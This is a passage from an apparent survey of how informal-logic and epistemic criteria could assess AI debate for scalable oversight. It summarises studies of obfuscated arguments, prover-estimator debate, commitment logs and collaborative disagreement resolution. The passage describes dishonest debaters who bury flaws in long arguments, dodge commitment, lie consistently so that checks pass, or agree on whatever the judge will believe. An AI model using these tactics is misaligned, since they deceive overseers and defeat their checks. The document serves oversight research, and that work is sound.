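In September 2026, Henselmans and colleagues reported an attempt to automate that work. Each of their nine models defended its verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. The procedure had four phases:

1. The model gave a verdict. The researchers separated the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it presented to the reader, and put each through the remaining phases.
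2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argument scheme in the text, normally from a list of 13, and rewrote that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently scored each answer for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, with the lowest of three scores counting as a failure. They then scored the whole defence on the same three criteria and recorded whether the model had kept to a stable position.

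This produced 6,778 scored cells, each containing one judge's scores for one defence. The design allowed for 7,200, but OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, which ruled out 400, and refusals and processing errors eliminated another 22. The judges agreed on failures 89.6% of the time, and human reviewers settled the 352 disagreements.

Nearly all the failures were on sufficiency. The models seldom failed on acceptability, and relevance failures stayed below 0.5% for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on at least one criterion in 54.8% of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while no other model exceeded 13%. Claude was also one of the judges, but GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency about as often as Claude did.

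Defences with low sufficiency scores on individual answers were about as long as those with high scores but hedged more, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cells. More often, they weakened a claim after someone questioned it.

These scores cannot show whether a model was right to weaken its claim. Suppose the bracket's defender, asked about heat, replies that the bracket might not hold above 80°C. If the tests stopped at 80°C, the defender has made an honest correction. If the tests went much higher, the defender may be avoiding a commitment. Judges could mark down the weaker claim in either case, so a debate protocol that rewarded high sufficiency scores could penalise a debater for admitting real uncertainty. Henselmans and colleagues searched for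 open concessions, such as "you're right", to help distinguish honest corrections from evasion, but 96.7% of the defences contained none.

The researchers also compared the reasoning of every model except GPT-5.4 with its public justification. Each of these eight models used a different main scheme in the two texts on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and Llama 3.3 did so on 42%. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their reasons in whatever form is easiest to defend briefly. Some of the mismatches may be classification errors, since a single model classified all the schemes. The researchers had only the providers' summaries of the reasoning for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these summaries may be inaccurate.

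The mismatch means the argument in a transcript may not be the one that led the debater to its answer. This is not a defect by informal logic's criterion, which applies to the argument as written. If the quoted load tests show that the bracket will hold, they do so however the debater reached its answer.

A well-defended verdict may also be false. These dilemmas had no answer key, so the study could not measure how often a good defence went with a right answer. In a debate, both sides might pass the test, and the judge could not then use it to choose between them. The study also included no planted faults, so the check's false-pass rate is unknown. The judges found almost no relevance failures. The models may have kept to the point, which is easy when answering a direct question, or the judges may have missed some irrelevant answers.

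### Believing a good argument for another reason

Even when an argument meets every requirement, something else may have persuaded the judge, such as the confident jargon around the quoted load tests. Inspecting the argument more closely will not reveal this, because the fault is in the judge's response.

A protocol could require the judge to name the premises that decided the matter, so that those premises can be checked. This would expose a judge who can cite only the defender's confidence, but it would miss one who was persuaded by the jargon and then cited the load tests because they were the respectable reason to give.

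### Flaws that nobody can find

Long arguments create a problem even for a judge who responds only to reasons. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the obfuscated arguments problem in physics debates between humans. A dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument in which every step looked plausible, and the honest debater could not find the faulty step.

If only one step in a hundred of an argument is wrong, spot checks will rarely find it. The honest opponent can only say that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. Each step may pass a check for acceptability and relevance even though the argument as a whole fails to prove its conclusion.

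*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large secret primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. If the opponent challenges a range, the debater divides it into smaller ranges and repeats the claim. To expose the error, the opponent has to pick the ranges that contain a factor, which amounts to factoring x. Neither debater can do this, because nobody knows an efficient method.

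One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. Some of the same researchers proposed such a protocol in 2024. Under it, the judge can no longer settle a huge argument by examining one small part.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed what the opponent has to do. In their protocol, the opponent does not need to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, and Bob, the estimator, begins by stating how probable he thinks the claim is. Each round then works as follows:

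1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and these marks determine whether the current claim counts as true.
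5. Alice receives a score and chooses one subclaim as the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw. Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim, and let m be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Let a be 1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Apart from a weight that grows with each round, Alice's score is

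a(m − p)

and Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice therefore profits only if she can tell in which direction Bob is wrong.

Suppose Alice says the bracket is safe because four subclaims are all true, covering the alloy, the load tests, the welds and the operating temperature. One of the four is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He gives each subclaim 75% and adds that exactly one of them is false. His figures are consistent, because every draw will contain one false subclaim and make the main claim false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low. Three times in four the subclaim is true and she gains 0.25, and one time in four it is false and she loses 0.75. Her average gain is

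0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw, and Bob did not have to find it.

Now suppose that all four subclaims are true, Alice knows this, and Bob gives the same figures. She says 75% is too low, the human judge finds the subclaim true, and she gains 0.25 every time. But if the argument had 100 essential subclaims, Bob could put each at 99%, and Alice would gain only 0.01. Bob loses very little by denying a true conclusion if he can spread his doubt over many subclaims.

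Honest arguments therefore have to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. A chain of 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such a chain with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of that group would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

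The researchers proved two results about a debate with d levels of subclaims. If Alice can answer every subquestion correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is also a Bob, using somewhat more computation than she does, who can hold her average payoff to about

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1)

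An overseer can therefore tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has taught her to answer correctly. The second result does not require stability, so Alice cannot get a high payoff against such a Bob by making an obfuscated argument.

This protection also makes some true claims lose. Even if the bracket's defender knows that every weld is sound, an argument that goes through the welds one by one is fragile. The defender loses unless they can find a sturdier argument, such as one based on repeated load tests of the whole part. For mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs and keeping the protocol for less exact claims.

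Alice must also know the answers to all the subquestions, which rules out conclusions that a model has learned from patterns in data and cannot break into parts it can answer. Each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims, because the limit on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 10^18 for twenty. But fewer subclaims per split means more levels, and each level divides Alice's guaranteed payoff by ρ. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, the payoff is 1/256, so training needs many debates to detect the difference between honest and dishonest play.

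The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers and so cannot be run in practice. It is not known whether ordinary training would produce him, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test the protocol on language models. The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability, but the researchers have since corrected it.

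Even if training succeeded, the guarantee would cover Alice's average performance over many questions. A judge deciding about one bracket could not treat a single debate as proof. The protocol also relies on the human judgements in the last round, so if people consistently misread a certain kind of test result, Alice and Bob would both learn to predict the misreading.

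## Whether the discussion was fair

A judge who cannot tell whether an argument is good may still notice that one side is arguing unfairly. Under the procedural criterion, a change of mind is reasonable if it results from a discussion that followed certain rules. The judge in the bracket debate would then focus more on whether the defender answered questions, described the opponent's objections accurately and withdrew claims that had failed, and would not have to decide how many load tests are enough.

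The best-known theory of this kind is pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop in the 1970s. They treat argument as a way for two parties to resolve a difference of opinion. One party, the protagonist, defends a claim, and the other, the antagonist, doubts it. Gascón explains in *Brothers in arms* that in the simplest case the antagonist only casts doubt, as a critic does when it attacks an answer without offering another. When two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each is both protagonist and antagonist.

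### Four stages and ten rules

As van Eemeren and Garssen explain in *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, an ideal discussion has four stages:

1. In the confrontation stage, the difference of opinion becomes clear. One debater says that the bracket will hold and the other says that it will fail.
2. In the opening stage, the parties settle the rules, who defends what, and which facts they both accept.
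3. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist argues for the claim and the antagonist questions the argument.
4. In the concluding stage, the parties decide whether the claim has survived.

Real discussions often leave the opening stage implicit. In AI debate, the experimenter sets the rules and roles, but a protocol need not make the debaters list what they both accept. Such a list would take little effort and would make it easier to catch a debater who later misstates what both accepted.

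Ten rules govern the discussion. The table gives an invented violation of each and the kind of check that could expose it.

| Rule | Violation in the bracket debate | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom: let the other party state and doubt claims. | The defender tells the judge to ignore the opponent because it is "only a small model". | Annotators. Software can enforce equal speaking space. |
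| 2. Burden of proof: defend a claim when asked. | Asked for evidence that the tests succeeded, the defender says, "Prove that they failed." | Software can find questions with no reply. Annotators decide whether a reply is a defence. |
| 3. Standpoint: attack only what the other party claimed. | The opponent says the bracket fails when hot. The defender refutes the claim that it fails when cold. | Annotators, who compare the attack with the original words. |
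| 4. Relevance: defend a claim only with relevant arguments. | The defender mentions the manufacturer's design awards. | Annotators. |
| 5. Unexpressed premises: own your unstated assumptions and do not invent the other party's. | The defender relies on room-temperature tests, then denies having assumed that the machine runs cool. | Annotators. |
| 6. Starting points: do not misstate what both parties accept. | The defender says, "We both accept that the load gauge was accurate." The opponent never did. | Software, if the protocol keeps a list of agreed points. Otherwise annotators. |
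| 7. Validity: do not present invalid reasoning as logical proof. | The opponent says that every bracket that failed had a crack, this one has a crack, and so it must fail. | Software, once someone has translated the argument into logic. |
| 8. Argument schemes: use suitable schemes correctly. | The defender cites a metallurgist who works on extraction. | Annotators, with the critical questions for the scheme. |
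| 9. Concluding: give up a claim whose defence has failed, and a doubt that the other party has answered. | The only load test turns out to concern another bracket. The defender repeats its claim without new support. | Annotators, who must first decide whether the defence failed. |
| 10. Usage: speak clearly and do not deliberately misread the other party. | "The bracket passed" refers to a visual inspection in one speech and a load test in the next. | Annotators for ambiguity. Nobody can read from the transcript whether a misreading was deliberate. |

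Most of these checks need human or model judgement, and some of that judgement is unreliable. Rule 5 requires a checker to identify unstated premises, and some trained annotators disagree widely on this task. Rules 7 and 8 require a checker to judge an argument's quality separately from its conclusion. Gascón cites an experiment in which 71% of participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while 56% accepted valid arguments with unbelievable ones. A judge who already trusts the manufacturer could make the same mistake while trying to apply the rules properly.

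A judge can also be right to change their mind in a debate that contains a violation. If the defender insults the opponent and then quotes genuine and sufficient load tests, the insult breaks the freedom rule, but the tests still support the claim. Pragma-dialecticians call every violation a fallacy because it obstructs the resolution of the dispute. An overseer who rejected every verdict from a debate with a violation would reject some well-supported ones.

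*The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) sets out two tests that van Eemeren and Grootendorst proposed for the ten rules. The rules must be suited to resolving disagreements, and the people who argue must be willing to accept them. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst supported the first claim by showing which traditional fallacy each rule blocks. The same paper restates the rules as rights that each party holds against the other. For example, the opponent has a right to relevant arguments from the defender. This suggests having the opponent report violations, since it has followed the argument and gains if the defender loses. But the judge is not a party and has no such rights, so a mistake that suits both debaters may go unreported.

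### Trying to win within the rules

Both sides in a zero-sum debate are trying to win, which does not by itself break any of the ten rules. From the late 1990s, van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser studied what they called strategic manoeuvring, in which an arguer tries to be effective while remaining reasonable. An arguer can choose which points to raise, adapt them to the audience and decide how to present them. The bracket's defender might begin with the load tests, explain them without technical terms for a judge who is not an engineer, and end the speech with the number of successful tests so that the judge remembers it.

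Strategic manoeuvring "derails" when a debater breaks a rule of discussion in order to win. The defender may legitimately adapt to the judge by explaining what a load test is. But if the defender notices that the judge dislikes long arguments and so falsely says that both sides have already agreed about heat, this violates the starting-point rule. A checker therefore needs to identify the broken rule and cannot just object that a speech was designed to persuade.

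The ten rules still allow much that an overseer might dislike, because none of them requires debaters to volunteer evidence against their own side. *The Rabbit In The Hat* quotes an example of such a rule from James Johnson's 1962 set, which required arguers to collect all the relevant evidence, not only what supported their view.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a more demanding ideal for discussion, in which nobody who could contribute is excluded, everyone has an equal voice, nobody is coerced, and participants can speak their honest opinion without deception. AI debate fails the honesty condition whenever the protocol assigns a debater an answer it believes to be wrong. The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their answers, so they are not instructed to defend a falsehood, but they are still rewarded if they win with one.

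Pragma-dialectics avoids this difficulty by leaving sincerity out of its rules. Van Eemeren and Garssen assess the public commitments that people take on by speaking and ignore their private states of mind. This suits AI debate, where nobody can reliably observe what a debater believes, but it also means a debater could lie throughout and still follow most of the rules.

### What kind of conversation it is

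Some moves are fair in one kind of conversation and unfair in another. A seller may refuse to name the lowest acceptable price, but a witness may not refuse to give the time of an accident. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, distinguished six main types of dialogue by their goals:

| Type | Goal | Example about the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Resolve a conflict of opinion | Two engineers argue about whether it will hold. |
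| Inquiry | Establish what is true | A laboratory investigates why one broke. |
| Information-seeking | Pass on information | A buyer asks for its rated load. |
| Deliberation | Decide what to do | A team chooses between two brackets. |
| Negotiation | Reach a deal | A buyer asks for a lower price. |
| Eristic dialogue | Defeat the other side | Two rivals quarrel in front of a customer. |

A shift from one type of conversation to another is legitimate if the participants recognise and accept it, as when engineers pause an argument to look up a figure. It is illegitimate if one party conceals the shift and takes advantage of expectations that no longer apply.

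AI debate mixes several types of dialogue. The debaters appear to hold a persuasion dialogue with each other, the judge often wants information, and the reward for winning pushes both debaters towards a quarrel. If the judge asks at what temperature the load tests stopped and the defender replies that they "covered normal use", the defender is arguing its case instead of giving the information the judge wanted. A protocol could make this easier to spot by marking the judge's factual questions and requiring a figure, a quotation or "I don't know" in reply. Software could check that the answer takes one of these forms, but not that it is true.

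### The commitment check

Walton and Krabbe also used commitment stores, which Charles Hamblin introduced in 1970. A commitment store is a running list of the claims a speaker has made or conceded and not withdrawn. Speakers must answer for the claims on their list, whether or not they believe them.

A dialogue model specifies how each kind of statement changes the lists. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) uses a model called DE, which was designed for educational debates. In DE, a speaker can assert a claim, ask whether it is true, ask for a reason, take it back or demand that the other party resolve it. A debater who is asked whether a claim is true may only affirm it, deny it or decline to commit.

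These moves yield a simple check on an AI debate. Software or a third party logs every claim and question, then flags three things: claims that contradict each other, questions that nobody answers, and claims that a debater drops or changes without saying so. The log of an invented exchange might look like this:

| Turn | What the debater says | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender: "All five brackets in the load test held." | New claim: five held. |
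| 2 | Opponent: "Did anyone test a bracket hot?" | Open question. |
| 3 | Defender: "The alloy is certified for industrial use." | New claim. **The question is unanswered.** |
| 4 | Opponent: "Did anyone test a bracket hot?" | The same question, still open. |
| 5 | Defender: "No. Nobody needed to." | Question answered. New claim: there was no hot test. |
| 6 | Opponent: "Where does the report say that five held?" | Challenge to the claim in turn 1. |
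| 7 | Defender: "The four that held are enough, and the hot test agrees with them." | **Silent withdrawal:** five has become four. **Contradiction:** there is now a hot test. |

The judge can see that something is wrong in turn 7 without understanding metallurgy. The checker doesn't need the engineering report either, so this check is useful when only the transcript is available.

Finding unanswered questions is the easiest part, because software can match each question to a reply and a person can judge whether the reply addresses it. Finding contradictions takes more work, since a debate with 20 logged claims has 190 pairs to compare, and one with 40 claims has 780. Comparing every pair can still miss a contradiction that involves three claims. Suppose the defender says that the machine runs at 95°C, that the tests stopped at 80°C and that the tests covered every working temperature. Any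 two of these claims could be true together, but not all three.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of claims grows. A debate with 20 claims has 190 pairs of claims. If software wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs, each independently, about 85% of consistent debates of that size would contain at least one false flag, because 0.99¹⁹⁰ is about 0.15. Debaters should therefore be asked about a flag before they lose the debate because of it. They could then explain why the claims are consistent or openly withdraw one of them.

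The protocol also has to specify how freely debaters may withdraw claims. Walton and Krabbe described a permissive kind of persuasion dialogue, where people may take back most claims, and a rigorous kind, where withdrawal is strictly limited. Without any penalty for withdrawal, a debater can make ten bold claims and take back whichever ones the opponent refutes, but too heavy a penalty gives an honest debater who finds an error a reason to conceal it. Weakening a claim is harder to regulate than dropping it, and in Henselmans and colleagues' study, models defending moral verdicts weakened their claims more often than they contradicted themselves.

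The most serious false pass occurs when a debater lies consistently. If a defender invents a second round of tests and describes it the same way every time, the log will contain no contradictions about it. The check works best against debaters who change their story under pressure, and it should be used alongside a check of quotations against the source.

### Making debaters commit

A log is not much use if a debater never says anything definite. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in their physics debates often avoided committing to a clear position. They claimed not to understand a question, called it badly specified, or asked a new question to regain control. The judge then had trouble remembering which objections were still unanswered.

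The researchers first tried making debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, which revealed a problem with ambiguity. In their example, a debater wrongly claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent attacks the first part, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent attacks the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds fine by itself, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

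They proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent may question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which has no access to what came later, and show the answer to the judge. Here, the opponent asks whether "between" includes the endpoints. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the meaning that suits the debater. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the claim that there are two primes in that range is false. If it includes 5 in both ranges, the two counts can no longer be added, because 5 would be counted twice. If copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency.

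Cross-examination helps with the commitment check because it records a debater's commitments before the debater knows which ones will be inconvenient. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge has to read only the answers that matter. The method suits AI systems because people can copy them exactly. The human debaters had to imitate this copying by going back to an earlier point and replaying the debate in good faith.

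Barnes and Christiano also showed that, in the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Like the original result, this assumes debaters of unlimited ability. In practice, the researchers found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not measure its error rates. A debater might still give answers too vague to contradict, or an opponent might ask something so obscure that two honest copies of the same debater answered differently, which would produce a false alarm.

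### Whether models can do the checking

Logging hundreds of debates by hand would be expensive, so developers would probably give the job to a model. De Wynter and Yuan compared how well models debate with how well they assess debates. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between models. In some, the model followed the rules of DE. At first, it sometimes questioned every statement a person made, and the researchers had to limit its questions.

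The debating models were persuasive. When groups of five people listened to audio versions, those who did not know an AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the groups that knew.

Five professional annotators and four other models then assessed the arguments in the transcripts, including whether a debater's reasons were consistent and whether the debater had addressed counterarguments. The annotators agreed closely with one another (0.86, corrected for chance). Agreement between the models and the annotators ranged from about 0 to 0.6, and no model averaged more than 0.3. On consistency, the criterion closest to the commitment check, agreement with the annotators was 0.6 for GPT-4o and 0 for Phi-3.5.

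De Wynter and Yuan's study gives only limited support to their conclusion that models can sustain a convincing debate without understanding it. The models that assessed the debates were different from the ones that took part, so the study did not show that any single model could debate convincingly without understanding the debate. A model may also disagree with annotators about a debate it understands. And all four assessors, which included o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current models could have much lower error rates.

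The results give two reasons for caution about model checkers. First, a model's skill in debate is weak evidence of how well it would check one, so someone has to measure its errors on the particular task, such as finding silent withdrawals. Second, the annotators agreed at 0.86 about the parts of the arguments but only at 0.41 about who had won, so there may be no reliable human answer about the overall winner to compare a checker with. A checker should therefore get narrow questions about particular claims. The models also picked the second player, usually an AI system, as the winner 62% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the annotators. They could be favouring AI-written arguments or whoever comes second.

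### Fair agreement on an unjustified claim

Even a perfect check would show only that the debaters had kept the rules. Harvey Siegel and John Biro have argued since the early 1990s that this is not enough to make a change of mind reasonable. Their main objection has four premises:

1. According to pragma-dialectics, a change of mind is reasonable if it results from a discussion that kept the rules.
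2. The rules let the parties decide which claims to accept without argument.
3. The parties may accept a claim that neither has good reason to believe.
4. If a conclusion depends on such a claim, the discussion has not justified it.

Two people can follow every rule of pragma-dialectics and still reach an unjustified belief, which the theory would count as reasonable. *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism* (Siegel and Biro, 2006) gives the example of two white racists, one of whom plans to vote for a black candidate. The other reminds him of their shared low opinion of black people's abilities, and he changes his mind. They have resolved their disagreement from a premise they both accept, but their prejudice is no reason to vote against anyone. The parties could also share a bad rule of inference, such as the gambler's fallacy of expecting a coin to land tails because it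 has just landed heads several times.

Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, defend the parties' freedom to choose their premises. They say that people need argument most when there is no agreed way to decide what is true, and that an observer who thinks a premise absurd might be mistaken. They leave it to the disciplines to work out which premises are acceptable. They are stricter about inference. If an argument scheme doesn't help the parties test a claim critically, the parties reach only a "pseudo-resolution", even if both accept the scheme.

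Siegel and Biro reply in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma* (2010) that this concedes their main point about premises. They also argue that nobody can assess critical testing without some idea of what counts as a good reason. Suppose someone claims that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. Showing that it has the lowest population density is a strong objection, but mentioning its beautiful canals is not, because only the density figure, if true, supports the opposite conclusion. A theory that values criticism therefore has to include judgments of how well evidence supports a claim, which pragma-dialecticians had hoped to avoid.

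Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, adds that the rules can silence the better-informed party, because they require arguers to retract any claim they cannot defend from shared premises, even if they have good grounds for it. Lumer reports that David Botting, who defended pragma-dialectics against him, admitted that this rule was too strict. The problem could be severe in AI debate. If the opponent knows that a certain kind of weld fails in heat, but the defender refuses to accept any premise that would show it, the opponent has to retract a true claim.

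Garssen has since replied to a recent paper by Siegel, and Siegel answered in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments* (2024). For AI debate, the objection to the premises seems decisive. Garssen and van Laar explain why people may want to argue from whatever they accept, but the overseer wants to know whether the bracket will hold. Two debaters built from the same model may also share its mistakes. If both assume that room-temperature tests are a good guide to a hot machine, neither will challenge the assumption, and the overseer will find nothing wrong in the commitment log. Siegel, Biro and Lumer would instead judge the change of mind by the evidence for the belief.

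### Debaters who may not concede

Pragma-dialectics also fits AI debate poorly because a critical discussion resolves a disagreement only when the protagonist gives up the claim or the antagonist gives up the doubt. AI debaters are trying to convince a judge, and many protocols require them to defend their answers to the end. Even where they may concede, a zero-sum reward gives them no reason to. The concluding rule requires a debater to withdraw a claim whose defence has failed, so a debater instructed to defend a hopeless answer to the end has to break either the rule or the instructions.

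A protocol could allow concessions on smaller points while the main answers stay fixed. A more radical option is to let the two systems change their answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this in a study they presented in July 2026. They took multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks and kept 620 cases in which two models had initially disagreed and one of them was right. The two models then followed this procedure for up to five turns:

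1. Each model reads the other's last argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise, step or subquestion on which they disagree.
2. It reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. It writes a new argument.
4. The discussion stops if the models agree. Otherwise, it goes to another turn.

A weaker model then read the transcript and chose an answer. The table gives its average accuracy under four conditions.

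| Condition | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Standard debate with fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The collaborative procedure outperformed debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and benchmarks. Debate did no better overall than tossing a coin between the two proposed answers, and it did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments.

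However, the judge had little effect on the result in the collaborative condition. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases on each benchmark, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the accuracy of the two models. In each pair, one model's first answer was right much more often than the other's. Someone who knew which model was better and always took its first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judge was after the discussion.

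The collaborative procedure's advantage over debate remained when Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was initially right about half the time. It did better in 11 of 12 combinations, with an average accuracy of about 59% against 42%. But its advantage depended on the judge. With one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups.

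The study also found the outcome that worries Siegel and Biro. In about a third of the cases, the models persuaded each other of the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The judge had no unresolved disagreement as a warning and nearly always accepted the result. The models' stated confidence was a poor warning too, because they were most likely to go wrong when they were confident in a mistaken answer.

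The procedure assumes that both models follow their instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues think it is about as vulnerable as debate to a model that doesn't do this, and they did not use it in training. If developers rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, the models would have a reason to agree on whatever the judge was likely to believe, and no opponent would gain by objecting.

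## Whether the belief follows the evidence and the truth

Debaters can keep every rule and still leave the judge with a belief that the evidence does not support, so two criteria from epistemology apply to the belief itself. The first, proportion, is that the judge's credence should move as far as the evidence warrants and no further. The second, truth-conduciveness, is that a way of forming beliefs is good if it tends to produce true ones. Suppose the bracket's judge moves from 40% to 90%. An overseer needs to know how strong the quoted load tests were to apply the first criterion, and how often judges are right after debates of this kind to apply the second.

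### How far the evidence should move the judge

The usual way to measure proportion is with probability. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argued that many textbook fallacies are forms of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. They measured that strength with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. According to *Rational argument, rational inference*, this gives psychologists a standard for everyday arguments, for which logic offers little guidance.

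One of Hahn and Oaksford's examples is the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. Suppose the bracket's defender says that the inspectors reported no cracks, so there are none. If the inspectors used X-rays and would have missed only one crack in ten, this report is ten times as probable for an uncracked bracket as for a cracked one. If they only glanced at the bracket and would have missed nine cracks in ten, the report is about 1.1 times as probable. Arguments of this form can therefore be strong or nearly worthless, depending on how likely the inspectors were to find a crack if there was one.

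The figures 10 and 1.1 are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule can be written as

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose 90% of sound brackets and 30% of unsound ones pass a load test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. The judge's initial credence of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a credence of 67%.

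The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how strong the judge took the evidence to be. A judge who moves from 40% to 90% because of this one test has gone from odds of 2/3 to odds of 9, an increase by a factor of 13.5. The test justifies only a factor of 3, so the judge has treated it as 4.5 times as strong as it is.

| Credence after the test | Ratio the judge acted on | Compared with the true ratio of 3 |
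|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | Half as strong |
| 67% | 3 | Correct |
| 80% | 6 | 2 times too strong |
| 90% | 13.5 | 4.5 times too strong |
| 95% | 28.5 | 9.5 times too strong |

The arithmetic takes almost no effort if the judge already reports a credence after every round, as the judges did in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. The result is less reliable near the ends of the scale. A judge who casually rounds 93% up to 95% raises the ratio in the table from 20 to 28.5.

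The right ratio also depends on who reports the evidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, note that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments are silent about the reliability of the source, whereas the Bayesian approach can include it. Suppose the judge cannot see the test result. The judge thinks it equally likely that the defender is reporting the result honestly and that the defender would claim a pass whatever had happened. The judge would then hear of a pass 95% of the time if the bracket is sound and 65% of the time if it is not. The ratio drops from 3 to about 1.5, and the credence that the judge is entitled to drops from 67% to 49%. (It drops further if the defender picked the test as the most favourable of several.)

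### Counting the same evidence twice

A judge can weigh each piece of evidence correctly on its own and still end up too confident. Suppose the defender quotes the load test in the first round, the manufacturer's summary of that test in the second, and a safety certificate based on it in the third. A judge who multiplies the odds by 3 each time goes from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Once the judge knows the test result, however, the summary and the certificate each have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would have reported the pass whether or not the bracket was sound. The judge's credence should therefore stay at 67%.

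A third party with the engineering report can check for this by tracing each item to the measurement it came from and counting each measurement once. A judge who has only the transcript can ask the debaters where each item came from. Partly shared evidence is harder to handle. If two different brackets are tested on the same load gauge, the tests are separate, but a faulty gauge would spoil both. The second test's ratio is then somewhere between 1 and 3, and tracing the test's origin does not determine the exact value.

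Something similar may have happened in the confirmation-bias study by Recchia and colleagues, in which people researched a model's answers online and became more confident even in the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that participants raised their confidence in an answer whenever they found support for any of the claims in it. A wrong answer can contain many true claims, so confirming one of them may be only weak evidence for the conclusion.

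### When nobody knows the right ratio

The example's pass rates for sound and unsound brackets are invented. A real judge seldom has such figures, and for evidence such as "most specialists agree" it is unclear what to count to get them. If nobody knows that the right ratio is 3, it is hard to object to a judge who acts as if it were 13.5. There are three partial replies to this problem.

An overseer can use a range. If an engineer is confident only that the ratio lies between 2 and 6, the judge should end up between 57% and 80%, and 90% is too high whatever the exact ratio. This produces more false passes, because a judge who ends at 79% passes even when the true ratio is 3.

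Several people can also estimate the ratio independently. Each would say how probable the test result is if the bracket is sound and how probable if it is unsound, without knowing which side cited the test or what the judge concluded. If three engineers arrive at ratios of 2, 3 and 8, even a ratio of 8 would take the judge only to 84%. This takes expert time, so an overseer might reserve it for whatever evidence moved the judge most. The method fails if the engineers share a mistake, such as overrating tests at room temperature.

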